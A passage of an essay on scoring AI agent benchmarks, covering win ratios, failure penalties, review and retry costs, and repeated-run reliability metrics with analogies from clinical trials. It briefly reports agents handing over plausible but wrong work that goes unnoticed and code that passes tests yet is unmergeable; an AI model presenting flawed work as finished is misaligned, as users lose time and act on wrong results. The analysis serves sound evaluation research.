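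Without a minimum margin for a win, the win ratio counts a one-second saving the same as a half-hour saving. The composite does reflect the size of the saving.

#### How to count ties

The win ratio can also exaggerate a difference because it leaves out ties. On a hard benchmark, an agent that completes 4% of its runs has a win ratio of about 2 against one that completes 2%, although both fail in 94% of pairs. *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials* (Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra, 2023) usually prefers win odds, which count each tie as half a win and half a loss. In TRILUMINATE, a trial of a repair for leaking heart valves, the win ratio is 1.48 and the win odds are 1.28.

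Pocock and colleagues think win odds are not insightful. They would keep the ratio and also report the win difference, which is the percentage of pairs won minus the percentage lost. On the hard benchmark the win difference is only 2 percentage points, which shows that the two agents nearly always both fail.

#### Same-task comparisons and circular results

Benchmarks can also compare two agents on the same task, whereas most trials can give each patient only one of the treatments. Thomsen, Gasparyan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretational challenges of the Win Ratio in analyzing Hierarchical Composite Endpoints*, use three imaginary patients to show how much this can matter. Their numbers work equally well as minutes saved on three tasks:

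| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent J | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Agent K | 6 | 2 | 4 |

Task by task, J wins two and loses one, a win ratio of 2. Comparing each of J's runs with all of K's gives J three wins and six losses, a win ratio of 0.5. The same-task comparison is not always more useful. Here it favors J even though K saves more time in total, 12 minutes to J's 9, because K's single win is large.

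With three or more agents, pairwise wins may not produce a ranking. Suppose Agent L saves 2, 4 and 9 minutes on its three runs, M saves 1, 6 and 8, and N saves 3, 5 and 7. If each agent's runs are compared with all of another's, L beats M in five of the nine pairs, M beats N in five, and N beats L in five. Each win ratio is 1.25, and no agent ranks first. Thomsen and colleagues warn that treatments can beat one another in a circle like this. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) proves that such circles exist and gives conditions that rule them out.

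Individual runs are easier to rank than agents. *Sample size determination for win statistics in cluster-randomized trials* (2025) notes that a fixed list of outcomes puts all cases in one consistent order if the data are complete. A benchmark could therefore pool every agent's runs, rank them from worst to best and order the agents by their average rank. L, M and N would tie, each with an average rank of 5. The ranking is always consistent, but adding or removing one agent can change the order of the others.

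### Testing the methods on simulated trials

Serpa Neto and colleagues compared several of these methods on simulated data, where they knew the treatment's true effect. They simulated 3,000 trials with 300 patients in each group. Every patient had a set chance of dying, and survivors' ventilation times followed an exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones. A test's power was the percentage of trials in which it found a significant difference, in either direction.

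One of the methods is a hierarchical t test. If more treated than control patients die, the researchers judge the trial neutral or negative. Otherwise, they use a t test to compare ventilator-free days among survivors only. The table gives the power of four methods: the hierarchical t test, an ordinary t test on ventilator-free days, the win ratio, and Fisher's exact test, which compares only deaths.

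| Deaths, treated v. control | Days on ventilator, treated v. control | t test | Win ratio | Hierarchical t test | Deaths only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15% v. 25% | 7.0 v. 7.0 | 72% | 58% | 5% | 84% |
| 15% v. 25% | 6.0 v. 7.0 | 94% | 90% | 39% | 84% |
| 15% v. 20% | 5.0 v. 6.5 | 81% | 85% | 80% | 32% |
| 15% v. 16% | 5.0 v. 8.0 | 90% | 96% | 65% | 5% |
| 15% v. 15% | 5.0 v. 8.0 | 86% | 95% | 52% | 4% |
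| 15% v. 20% | 6.5 v. 5.0 | 5% | 12% | 79% | 32% |

In the last row, the treatment prevents deaths but keeps survivors on the ventilator longer. The ordinary t test had a power of 5%, no better than its false-alarm rate when there is no difference, because the two groups lie almost on the same curve of equal scores. Treated patients average about 0.85 × (28 − 6.5) = 18.3 ventilator-free days, and control patients about 0.80 × (28 − 5) = 18.4. The t test correctly showed almost no difference between these averages, although the treatment changed both survival and time on the ventilator.

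The hierarchical t test had a much higher power, 79%, but it mostly detected the treatment's disadvantage. Because the treatment lowers mortality, the treated group has more deaths in only about 5% of such trials, so researchers nearly always go on to compare the survivors and find that treated survivors spent longer on the ventilator. The lower death rate allows this comparison to go ahead but adds nothing to its result. In the first row of the table, where the treatment cut deaths from 25% to 15% and did nothing else, the hierarchical t test had a power of only 5%, against 84% for the test of deaths alone.

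When the effects conflicted, the win ratio had a power of 12%, little better than the ordinary t test. In every scenario, its power was within two percentage points of that of the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks patients by their ventilator-free days. The two methods rank patients in nearly the same order, since ventilator-free days already put deaths at the bottom and sort the other patients by time. The only difference is that the win ratio puts survivors who were still on the ventilator above patients who died.

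Separate tests would not have fully solved the problem either. In the conflicting scenario, the test of deaths alone had a power of 32%, so it would have missed the benefit in about two trials in three. Reporting the components would at least have let readers see that fewer treated patients died and that survivors took longer to recover, even when a difference wasn't significant.

Chen, Harhay and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Power and Performance of Strategies to Analyze Composites of Survival*, ran another simulation with 14 scenarios, based partly on a registry of real patients. Every method they tested, including a hurdle model, performed poorly when the treatment affected only deaths or only ventilation time. The best method depended on how the treatment affected each component. Researchers rarely know this in advance, and many don't allow for it when they plan a trial. Only one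 of the 26 trials that Renard Triché and colleagues reviewed accounted for mortality in its sample size estimate.

### Rankings and selective reporting

Supporters of a single score reply that two numbers don't produce a ranking when one agent leads on completion and another on savings. With twenty agents, there might be several that no other agent beats on both.

They also worry about selective reporting. B's developers could truthfully advertise "36 minutes saved" while A's advertised "90% completed". Testing two measures also raises the risk of a false positive. If two agents are identical and researchers run independent tests of completion and savings at the 5% level, the chance of at least one significant difference is almost 10%. Thomsen and colleagues count avoiding this problem as an advantage of composites.

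But researchers can also choose a composite selectively. The DAPA-MI trial tested the drug dapagliflozin in 4,017 heart attack patients. Its main outcome was originally cardiovascular death or a hospital stay for heart failure. When too few of these events occurred, the investigators replaced it with a list of seven outcomes, from death down to weight loss. They made the change before they knew the results for each group. The drug had no clear effect on the original outcome, but its win ratio on the new list was 1.34 (P < 0.001), mostly because treated patients lost weight. Pocock and colleagues doubted that this was a meaningful benefit.

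In TRILUMINATE, the win came almost entirely from a questionnaire, which patients answered knowing whether they had received the heart-valve repair. The treated group did no better on deaths or hospital stays. In both trials, readers could see which components produced the win because the results for each one were available.

The best protection against selective reporting is to choose the scoring rule in advance and publish every component, with or without a composite score. *Worst-Case Win Ratios Under Partially Specified Outcome Hierarchies* (2026) offers a method for researchers who agree that death is the most important outcome but disagree on how to rank the others. Before they look at which patients received the treatment, they write down every ranking and threshold they consider reasonable. They then report the smallest win difference that any of these rules produces.

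Benchmark designers could similarly name several reasonable rules in advance and call one agent better only if it leads under all of them. A and B would remain unranked, because A wins under the contest rule and B wins under the win ratio without a margin.

Readers can still use a single score when completion and savings are published separately, because they can multiply the two to get the composite. A benchmark that ranks agents can print all three figures in the same row.

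## The case for charging failures more, or less, than zero

A reader who knows an agent's completion rate and its saving per completed run still has to decide how much each failure matters. One way is to price failures in the same units as the savings:

net saving = completion rate × saving per completed run − failure rate × cost of a failure

The loss from a failure is how much worse off the user is than if they had never tried the agent, so it is negative if the failed run leaves behind useful work. A composite score that counts failed runs as zero is the special case in which this loss is exactly zero.

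Agents A and B tie at 21.6 minutes in that case and in no other:

| Effect of each failed run | Agent A (10% fail) | Agent B (40% fail) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Partial work saves 10 minutes | 22.6 minutes | 25.6 minutes |
| No gain or loss | 21.6 minutes | 21.6 minutes |
| User loses 15 minutes | 20.1 minutes | 15.6 minutes |
| User loses 60 minutes | 15.6 minutes | −2.4 minutes |

Each extra minute lost to a failure lowers B's average time saved by 0.4 minutes and A's by 0.1. B stops saving time on average once each failure wastes 54 minutes, and A once each failure wastes 216.

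Most pairs of agents don't tie when failures score zero. The penalty per failure at which their ranking reverses is the gap between their composites divided by the gap between their failure rates. If B saved 40 minutes per completed run instead of 36, its composite would be 24, which is 2.4 minutes above A's. Dividing 2.4 by 0.3 gives a penalty of 8 minutes. B would be the better choice if a failure wastes less time than that, and A if it wastes more, so someone choosing between them doesn't need an exact estimate for their own failures.

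### Failures that users notice at once, late or never

How much harm a failure does depends heavily on when someone notices it. If an agent stops and reports that it couldn't finish, the user loses a minute or two. If it returns a plausible spreadsheet with a wrong formula, the user may find the mistake after half an hour of checking, or after a deadline has passed. If nobody finds it, people act on the wrong figures, and the harm can far exceed the value of the original task.

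Suppose these three kinds of failure cost 2, 30 and 600 minutes, and the two agents fail in different ways:

| | Cost of each | A's failures per 100 runs | B's failures per 100 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noticed at once | 2 minutes | 4 | 36 |
| Noticed late | 30 minutes | 2 | 3 |
| Never noticed | 600 minutes | 4 | 1 |
| Net saving per run | | −3.1 minutes | 14.0 minutes |

B still fails four times as often as A, but it is now the much better agent because nearly all its failures are obvious. Almost all of A's losses come from its four unnoticed errors.

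*Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) ranks language models by their average cost per query, with the lowest being best. This is the sum of the dollar cost of running the model, a price for the time the user waits, a price if the answer is wrong, and a separate price if the model declines to answer. A benchmark that records only pass or fail doesn't provide enough data for this calculation, because it counts both wrong answers and refusals as failures.

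### How long people take to repair an agent's code

Programmers can often repair a failed run instead of starting again. In its August 2025 *Research Update*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how long such repairs take. It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, and 1.3 hours on average.

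The agent's code passed the developers' tests in 38% of runs. The researchers then read the code from 15 runs, including four that had passed. None of it was ready to merge into the project without substantial further work. In all four passing runs, the agent had not written adequate tests of its own, and in three its documentation was inadequate.

METR estimated that a person would need an average of 42 minutes to make the code mergeable across all runs, and 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests, which implies about 48 minutes for the 11 that had failed. Writing the code from scratch took 78 minutes, so even the failed runs appear to have saved about half an hour each. In the net-saving formula, the time lost to each failure would be about −30 minutes.

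The scoring rule makes a big difference to these 15 runs. If only mergeable code counts as a success, every run failed and the zero-scored composite is zero. If passing the tests counts as a success that saves the full 78 minutes, the composite is 4 ÷ 15 × 78, or about 21 minutes. If each run instead counts as 78 minutes minus its repair time, the average saving is 36 minutes. (These sums assume that the 78-minute average holds for the 15 tasks and that the agent's running time costs the developer nothing.)

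The real savings were probably smaller. METR called its repair times very rough. Its researchers compared the agent's code with the finished human version, but a developer in real use has no such version and must first work out what is wrong. The tasks came from an earlier METR experiment in which AI tools slowed experienced developers down. The sample was also small, covering one agent in a basic setup and two projects with high standards for documentation and testing.

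In a larger study published in March 2026, METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 code changes written by agents. Five models produced the changes while working on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests. That figure is adjusted for the maintainers' strictness, as they also rejected about 32% of the human changes that the projects had once accepted.

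The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes ranged from poor style to code that broke something else or didn't fix the problem. A bug that passes the tests is more dangerous than poor style, which a reviewer can see, because the bug might go unnoticed without a careful review. The maintainers recorded how long each review took and how long they would need to write the change themselves, but METR's main results are merge decisions, not repair times. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so neither set of results describes the agents of late 2026.

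### Counting the time for review and redoing

Users also spend time checking results that turn out to be fine. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, takes this time into account. Experts compared each model's work with a professional's on tasks from 44 occupations, without being told which was which. On the 220 tasks analyzed for speed and cost, a professional took 404 minutes on average to do the work, and an expert took 109 minutes to assess a model's version.

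Patwardhan and colleagues then estimated how long a task takes if the professional tries the model once, reviews the result and redoes the whole task if it isn't good enough:

time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

The win rate is how often experts preferred the model's work. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per task and won 39% of the time, so the estimate is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, which takes 404 minutes. A naive comparison of 404 minutes with 4.5 would make working with the model seem 90 times as fast.

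| Model | Win rate | Naive speedup | Try once, then redo | Keep retrying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 0.87× | 0.46× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 1.02× | 1.06× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 1.08× | 1.28× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 1.12× | 1.39× |

Including the time users spend reviewing and redoing the work reverses the order of the models. GPT-4o, the fastest model, slows its users down because they spend almost two hours on each review and then usually do the job themselves.

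Under the net-saving formula, the same figures imply that a success with GPT-5 saves about 290 minutes after review, and a failure wastes about 114 minutes on the run and the review. The net saving is 44 minutes per task, whereas scoring failures as zero would give 113. For GPT-4o, scoring failures as zero gives a saving of 37 minutes per task, which makes the tool look useful even though users would lose about 60. With reviews this long, a model must succeed on more than roughly 28% of tasks for users to save time by trying it.

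This method underrates the models in one respect. It assumes that a professional redoes every task on which the model didn't win, but much of that work was usable. When other experts graded the GPT-5 results that had lost, their most common verdict was "acceptable but subpar". About 29% of the ratings were for bad or catastrophic work, and in 23% the expert preferred the model's version. A professional who repaired the acceptable work instead, as METR's estimates assume, would save more time.

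The method is generous in another respect, because it leaves out the consequences of catastrophic mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. The experts put about 3% of GPT-5's failures in this category. If that rate applies to all of the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 didn't win, nearly 2 tasks in 100 would contain such a mistake. If reviewers missed them all and each took about 40 hours to put right, the average saving of 44 minutes would disappear. Professionals make serious mistakes too, and Patwardhan and colleagues also left out the consequences of those and the time needed to review human work.

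### Paying for retries

When runs are cheap, a user can respond to a failure by running the agent again. Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, turn this into a price for one correct answer:

cost-of-pass = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that an attempt succeeds

If an attempt costs $0.50 and succeeds a quarter of the time, the user needs four attempts on average, so a correct answer costs $2. Each failure adds only the price of the run. If a model never succeeds, the cost of a correct answer is infinite.

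Erol and colleagues compare this with the price of hiring an expert and take whichever is cheaper for each problem. On a 2024 mathematics competition, with an expert available, the average cost per problem was $2.03 using OpenAI's o3-mini and $14.01 using GPT-4o. On two-digit addition, which every type of model did accurately, the cheapest models did best.

Agents A and B tie again by this method when only running time is counted. A takes 36 minutes per attempt and succeeds 90% of the time, so a correct result takes 36 ÷ 0.9 = 40 minutes. For B, the figure is 24 ÷ 0.6, which is also 40 minutes. But if the user needs 10 minutes to check each attempt, a correct result takes 51 minutes with A and 57 with B. The last column of the GDPval table also includes review time in this calculation. For GPT-5, about 114 minutes divided by 0.39 gives 291 minutes per satisfactory result.

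The formula assumes that attempts are independent, so a failure doesn't make the next attempt less likely to succeed. If B always fails the same four tasks in ten, retrying those tasks will never help. Erol and colleagues partly deal with this by estimating a success rate for each problem and using the expert's price when the model's price is higher. Users who haven't measured those rates will find out that a task is hopeless only after paying for several failures.

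Retrying also requires someone to recognize a correct answer. Researchers have an answer key, but users often rely on a test or another model, which may accept wrong answers. Suppose a check passes every correct answer and 10% of wrong ones. If an agent is right 60% of the time, 64 of every 100 attempts pass, and 4 of those (about 6%) are wrong. If it is right only 20% of the time, 28 pass, and 8 of those (about 29%) are wrong. More retries won't lower either percentage, because the user stops at the first answer that passes.

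Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, showed that such false passes limit accuracy however much computing power the user uses. In their experiments the best number of attempts was often below 10, because beyond that the harm from wrong answers outweighed the benefit of extra correct ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) reports that stronger models' wrong answers pass fixed checks more often, and that adding more AI judges can make results worse if the judges share blind spots. Cost-of-pass is therefore most reliable for tasks where a dependable check keeps unnoticed failures rare.

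### Deaths below zero

Some hospital trials score death below zero. Derde, Gordon and colleagues (2025), in *Tocilizumab, sarilumab and anakinra in critically ill patients with COVID-19*, reported results from REMAP-CAP, an international trial of pneumonia treatments. Patients who died in hospital scored −1. Survivors scored the number of days, up to day 21, on which they needed no machines or drugs to support their breathing or circulation. A survivor who needed support throughout scored 0 and ranked above a patient who died, whereas both would score 0 under the usual rule for ventilator-free days.

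The statistical model in the main analysis used only the order of the outcomes, so scoring death as −1 simply ranked it last, and −100 would have given the same result. The number does matter in an average, where −1 makes death count as barely worse than three weeks of organ support. In the trial, 33.6% of patients on tocilizumab died, compared with 39.7% on anakinra. Scoring deaths as −1 instead of 0 widens the gap between the two averages by only 0.06 days, while scoring them as −21 would widen it by 1.3 days.

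An analysis that only ranks agents' results from best to worst could put failures last without anyone having to decide how bad they are. But it can't show whether an agent saves time overall, because that also depends on the size of the losses.

Other trials have given patients who died some credit. *Days alive and free as an alternative to a mortality outcome* used two scoring methods to re-analyze three comparisons of drugs for septic shock, a severe infection that causes dangerously low blood pressure. The first method credited patients who died with the days they had spent alive without support, so a patient who needed a ventilator for 5 days and died on day 12 scored 7. The second scored every patient who died as 0.

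When deaths earned credit for those days, norepinephrine did better than dopamine only on days free of drugs that raise blood pressure. When deaths scored zero, it also did better on days free of ventilation and days free of kidney support. Norepinephrine with dobutamine did better than epinephrine on days free of ventilation only when deaths scored zero. Both analyses used the same patients, so whether these differences appeared depended only on the rule for deaths. Some of the differences could still be due to chance, because the researchers compared several outcomes in each trial.

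### Timeouts that count double

Computer scientists have a similar problem when they compare solvers, which are programs for hard logic and planning tasks. They stop each run at a time limit, so they need a way to score the runs that didn't finish. Penalized average runtime, or PAR, counts an unfinished run as if it had taken a fixed multiple of the limit. The multiple is ten in PAR10 and two in PAR2, which was used in the 2021 SAT Competition for programs that try to satisfy a long list of logical conditions.

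With a 60-minute limit, and every failure counted as a timeout, A and B would have these average times:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Failure counts as 60 minutes | 38.4 minutes | 38.4 minutes |
| Failure counts as 120 minutes (PAR2) | 44.4 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Failure counts as 600 minutes (PAR10) | 92.4 minutes | 254.4 minutes |

The first row equals 60 minutes minus the zero-scored composite, so scoring a failure as zero is the same as using PAR with a multiple of one. PAR2 is the same as subtracting 60 minutes for each failure.

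Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, criticize all these choices. With a multiple of one, a failed run is charged the time limit itself, so it counts almost the same as a run that succeeds just before the limit. They argue that this implies solving the problem has no value. The criticism applies to agents if failed tasks stay undone, but not if office staff do every failed task by hand, because then the work gets finished either way and only the time differs.

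Graham and colleagues call larger multiples of the time limit arbitrary and note that a solver's score can improve just because the organizers extend the limit. PAR2 counts an unsolved problem as twice the limit, so a problem that takes 61 minutes counts as 120 with a 60-minute limit, but as 61 with a 62-minute limit. They would instead base the score on what the user gains by solving the problem, what each second of computing costs and how long the user can wait. When they re-scored part of the 2021 competition under several such rules, each rule gave a different top three.

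By 2009, the competition's organizers had asked whether much greater speed could make up for a solver's failing on one more problem, and had written that "the answer is probably not unique".

### Credit for getting close

Researchers on robot navigation have mostly moved in the other direction, giving failed runs more than zero. Under SPL, as *ObjectNav Revisited* pointed out, a robot that travels 30 meters and stops just short of the permitted area scores 0, the same as one that never moves. A variant called SoftSPL replaces success with progress toward the goal:

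SoftSPL = the average over all runs of (1 − d ÷ D) × ℓ ÷ max(p, ℓ)

D is the robot's distance from the goal at the start, and d is its distance at the end. As in SPL, ℓ is the length of the shortest path and p is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that starts 10 meters away and takes an efficient 10-meter route but stops 1 meter from the goal scores 0.9, while one that never moves scores 0. The formula in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (2022) gives a negative score to a robot that finishes farther from the goal than it started.

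*Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) recommends SoftSPL because it measures how well a robot navigates even when it fails. This lets developers see progress before the success rate rises. But SoftSPL does not separate success from failure. In these tests, a robot succeeds if it stops within 0.36 meters of the goal. On a direct 3.6-meter route, a robot that stops at that limit succeeds and scores 0.9, the same as the robot that failed by stopping a meter away. Both papers also report success and SPL.

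*MultiON (2020)* gives partial credit in a way that better suits multi-step tasks. Its robots must find several objects in order, and a measure called progress is the fraction they find. A robot that finds two of three objects scores 0.67 on progress and 0 on success. A second measure multiplies progress by path efficiency, just as SPL multiplies success by path efficiency.

Whether a failed run should get partial credit depends on what the unfinished work is worth. Two of three reports may be worth two-thirds of the full set. A database that an agent has moved two-thirds of the way to a new system may be worse than one it never touched, because someone has to undo the work first. Progress toward a goal is easier to measure than time saved, but it can't replace an estimate of how long a person would need to finish or undo the job.

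### Is any penalty arbitrary?

Supporters of zero can object that nobody knows how much harm a failure really does. Designers might set the penalty at 15 minutes or 60 for no good reason, or pick whichever number puts their own agent first. Even if a penalty didn't change how agents behave, it would change their ranking.

But scoring failures as zero is also a choice. It is simple, and it is correct when users notice failures at once and lose nothing from them. A and B tie only when the penalty for failure is zero, so choosing zero is not neutral between them. For GPT-4o on GDPval, it made an average loss of an hour look like a gain. A rough estimate of 100 minutes lost per failure would have been much more accurate.

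Designers can also derive a price from evidence. Zellinger and Thomson define the price of an error as the payment that would just make up for it. For a medical diagnosis, they multiplied an average malpractice payout of about $500,000 by their estimate of the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, roughly 1 in 1,500, and got about $333 per error. This figure is probably far too low because it leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, but anyone who disagrees with it can see which assumption to change.

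Users often don't need to know exactly what an error costs them. Zellinger and Thomson suggest finding the best model for a range of error costs, and say that the same model often stays best across much of that range. On hard mathematics questions, they found reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, to be the better choice once an error cost more than $0.01. If each minute of waiting cost $10, the threshold rose to $10 per error. A business that loses hundreds of dollars per mistake can use that result without knowing its exact loss.

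Benchmark designers could let readers decide how much to deduct for a failure. The net saving equals the composite minus the failure rate times that deduction, so anyone who has the composite and the completion rate can calculate it. For tasks where hidden errors do the most damage, readers would also need to know how many failures the agent reported and how many it handed over as finished work.

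## The case that only repeated runs measure reliability

Running each task once is enough to calculate completion rates, savings and the cost of failures, but it doesn't show whether the agent would get the same result on a second try. Supporters of repeated runs think reliability mainly means this consistency, so they object to any score based on single runs, regardless of how it counts failures.

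Agent A's 90% completion rate, like Agent B's 60%, has two possible explanations. A may have a 90% chance of success on every task, or it may always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. If every completed run saves the same amount of time, the composite is the same either way.

Running each task five times would reveal the difference. A should complete all five runs on about 59% of the tasks (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59) if its failures are random, and on 90% if it always fails the same tasks.

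### How pass^k works

The figures 0.59 and 0.90 are values of pass^5. The metric pass^k is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k separate runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. It comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark of customer-service work.

Researchers usually run each task n times, count the c successes and work out what share of all possible groups of k runs contains only successes:

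pass^k for one task = (number of ways to choose k of the c successes) ÷ (number of ways to choose k of the n runs)

For example, if an agent succeeds in four of five runs, six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so its pass^2 for the task is 0.6.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k runs. It rises as k grows, while pass^k falls. The table shows pass^k for agents A and B under both assumptions about their failures:

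| | 1 run | 2 runs | 5 runs | 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, random failures | 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% |
| A, fixed failures | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| B, random failures | 60% | 36% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| B, fixed failures | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A leads by 30 points on single runs. But if A's failures are random and B always fails the same tasks, B is slightly ahead at five runs and far ahead at 20.

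Fixed failures are better for a company that gives an agent the same jobs every morning, because staff soon learn which jobs to do themselves. Random failures are better if someone can spot them at once and try again. A would then complete 99% of tasks within two tries, whereas with fixed failures it would stay at 90% however many times it tried. If each user brings a different task and tries it once, both versions of A fail the same number of users.

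Pass^k also falls partly because any chance of failure compounds over more runs. An agent with a 99% chance of success on every task has a pass^k of 95% for five runs, 82% for 20 and 37% for 100. A low pass^20 therefore doesn't show that an agent is unusually erratic, and figures for different values of k aren't comparable. The sensible k is the number of times in a row a user needs the agent to succeed.

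### The Princeton framework

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, treat repeatability as only one part of reliability. Drawing on safety practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, the Princeton researchers divided reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics:

| Dimension | Question | What they measured |
| --- | --- | --- |
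| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Variation in results, actions and costs between runs |
| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, altered data formats or reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does it know when it is likely to fail? | How well its stated confidence matches its results |
| Safety | How much harm do its mistakes do? | How often it breaks rules, and how severe the breaches are |

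The metric closest to pass^k is outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = the average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of a task's runs that succeed. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. If A's failures are random, p is 0.9 on every task and A scores (2 × 0.9 − 1)² = 0.64. If A fails the same tasks every time, p is 0 on those tasks and 1 on the rest, so A scores 1 on every task and 1 overall.

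With few runs, the formula tends to overstate consistency. Over five runs of a task, an agent's observed success rate will often differ from its true rate by chance, and squaring makes these differences raise the average score. With five runs per task, A would score about 0.71 on average instead of 0.64, and an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would score 0.2 instead of 0.

A bigger problem is that an agent can get a perfect outcome consistency of 1 by always failing. One that completes 5% of its runs at random scores 0.81, well above A's 0.64, so the metric is useful only alongside a completion rate. By contrast, an agent that always fails scores 0 on pass^k.

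Consistency isn't always desirable. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. They advise users to leave out or reweight any dimension that doesn't suit their purpose.

#### The overall score is also a composite

Rabanser and colleagues also average consistency, predictability and robustness into one overall score. An agent that scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 on these gets 0.8 overall, the same as an agent that scores 0.8 on all three. Outcome consistency makes up a third of the consistency score, and so a ninth of the overall score. Changing A's failures from random to fixed would raise its overall score by just 0.04, if nothing else changed.

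This number has the same weakness as a composite of completion and savings. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other weightings may suit other uses and recommend looking at the individual metrics as well as the total.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score. They calculate the safety score by multiplying the share of tasks with a breach by the average severity of those breaches, then subtracting the result from 1. The most severe breaches have a severity of 1, so an agent that causes a catastrophe in 1% of tasks and behaves well in the rest would score 0.99. Averaging that with the other dimensions would raise almost any agent's overall score. They therefore report safety separately and treat it as a hard constraint, so no gain elsewhere can offset a decline in it.

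The same reasoning counts against averaging rare but very expensive failures, such as A's four unnoticed errors in the earlier example, into minutes saved.

#### What the Princeton tests found

The tests covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 of the original 50 airline tasks from τ-bench (the other 24 contained errors). Each model ran each task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, changed data formats and made tools fail 20% of the time.

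Accuracy rose steadily over those 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Agents that could solve a task often failed it on some runs. They tended to take the same kinds of action in each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used varied widely.

Most models handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence was closer to their average accuracy, but on GAIA they were no better than older ones at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. If Agent A reports 90% confidence after every run, its confidence matches its average accuracy but doesn't help identify the one run in ten that failed.

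Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, which makes their runs vary more. But a weak model also scores well on outcome consistency if it fails the same hard tasks every time, which may explain part of the pattern.

The evidence is limited to two benchmarks, with only one agent setup on each. The researchers also used the models' least random setting where they could, so the results may overstate consistency in ordinary use. The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are now at least a generation old. Princeton University's *Key Findings*, the summary page of the project's online dashboard, gives the same conclusions and recommends testing agents over several runs and under varied conditions.

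The framework doesn't support the claim that only repeated runs measure reliability. Consistency requires identical repeats, and robustness requires at least one more run under changed conditions. But researchers can measure predictability and safety by running each task once, if they record how confident the agent was and which rules it broke.

### When repeated runs change the ranking

More recent tests show that average success and repeated success can rank models differently. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models with ThinkingBox, a Microsoft system that imitates business software. The agents attempted each of 507 tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, 20 times. They talked to a simulated customer or employee and edited records in a database. A run passed only if the final records were exactly right, with no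 missing or extra changes. Some tasks also had rules for the agent's reply.

| Model | Completion rate | Tasks passed in all 20 runs | Tasks with mixed results | Tasks failed in all 20 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 38 | 415 | 54 |

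GPT-5.4's completion rate was 7 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's, but GPT-6 Astra had 103 more tasks that it passed in every run. If each completed run saved the same amount of time, a composite that scores failed runs as zero would rank GPT-5.4 ahead. Yet GPT-6 Astra would be the better choice for a company that wants to hand over a fixed set of jobs and stop checking them. GPT-5.4 could suit a company that can check results dependably and retry failed runs, since it passed 91% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra.

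(These counts are easier to compare than the pass^20 percentages that Li and colleagues published. Their formula gives partial credit for near misses, so a task passed in 19 of 20 runs counts as 0.36.)

At the best completion rate here, 66.5%, two models with similar averages can still differ greatly in how often they repeat a success. This also helps answer an objection that Rabanser and colleagues discuss, that separate tests of reliability are unnecessary because sufficiently capable models will also be reliable. The objection holds for a model that never fails, but none of the models here reached that level.

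These results also suggest that the Princeton finding of slow progress no longer holds for every developer. Claude Opus 5 passed 241 tasks in all 20 runs, compared with 70 for the older Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-6 Astra had mixed results on a quarter of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 on two-thirds. Kimi-K3, another recent model, had mixed results on 80%.

Some of the variation may come from the simulated customers, who can make an agent look inconsistent by giving it different information each time. An automated audit flagged about 10% of the customers' follow-up messages to GPT-5.4 for claims with no basis in the task, compared with 2% of those to Claude Opus 5. Human reviewers often disagreed when the audit flagged a message, so the true rates are uncertain.

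#### Failures that look like successes

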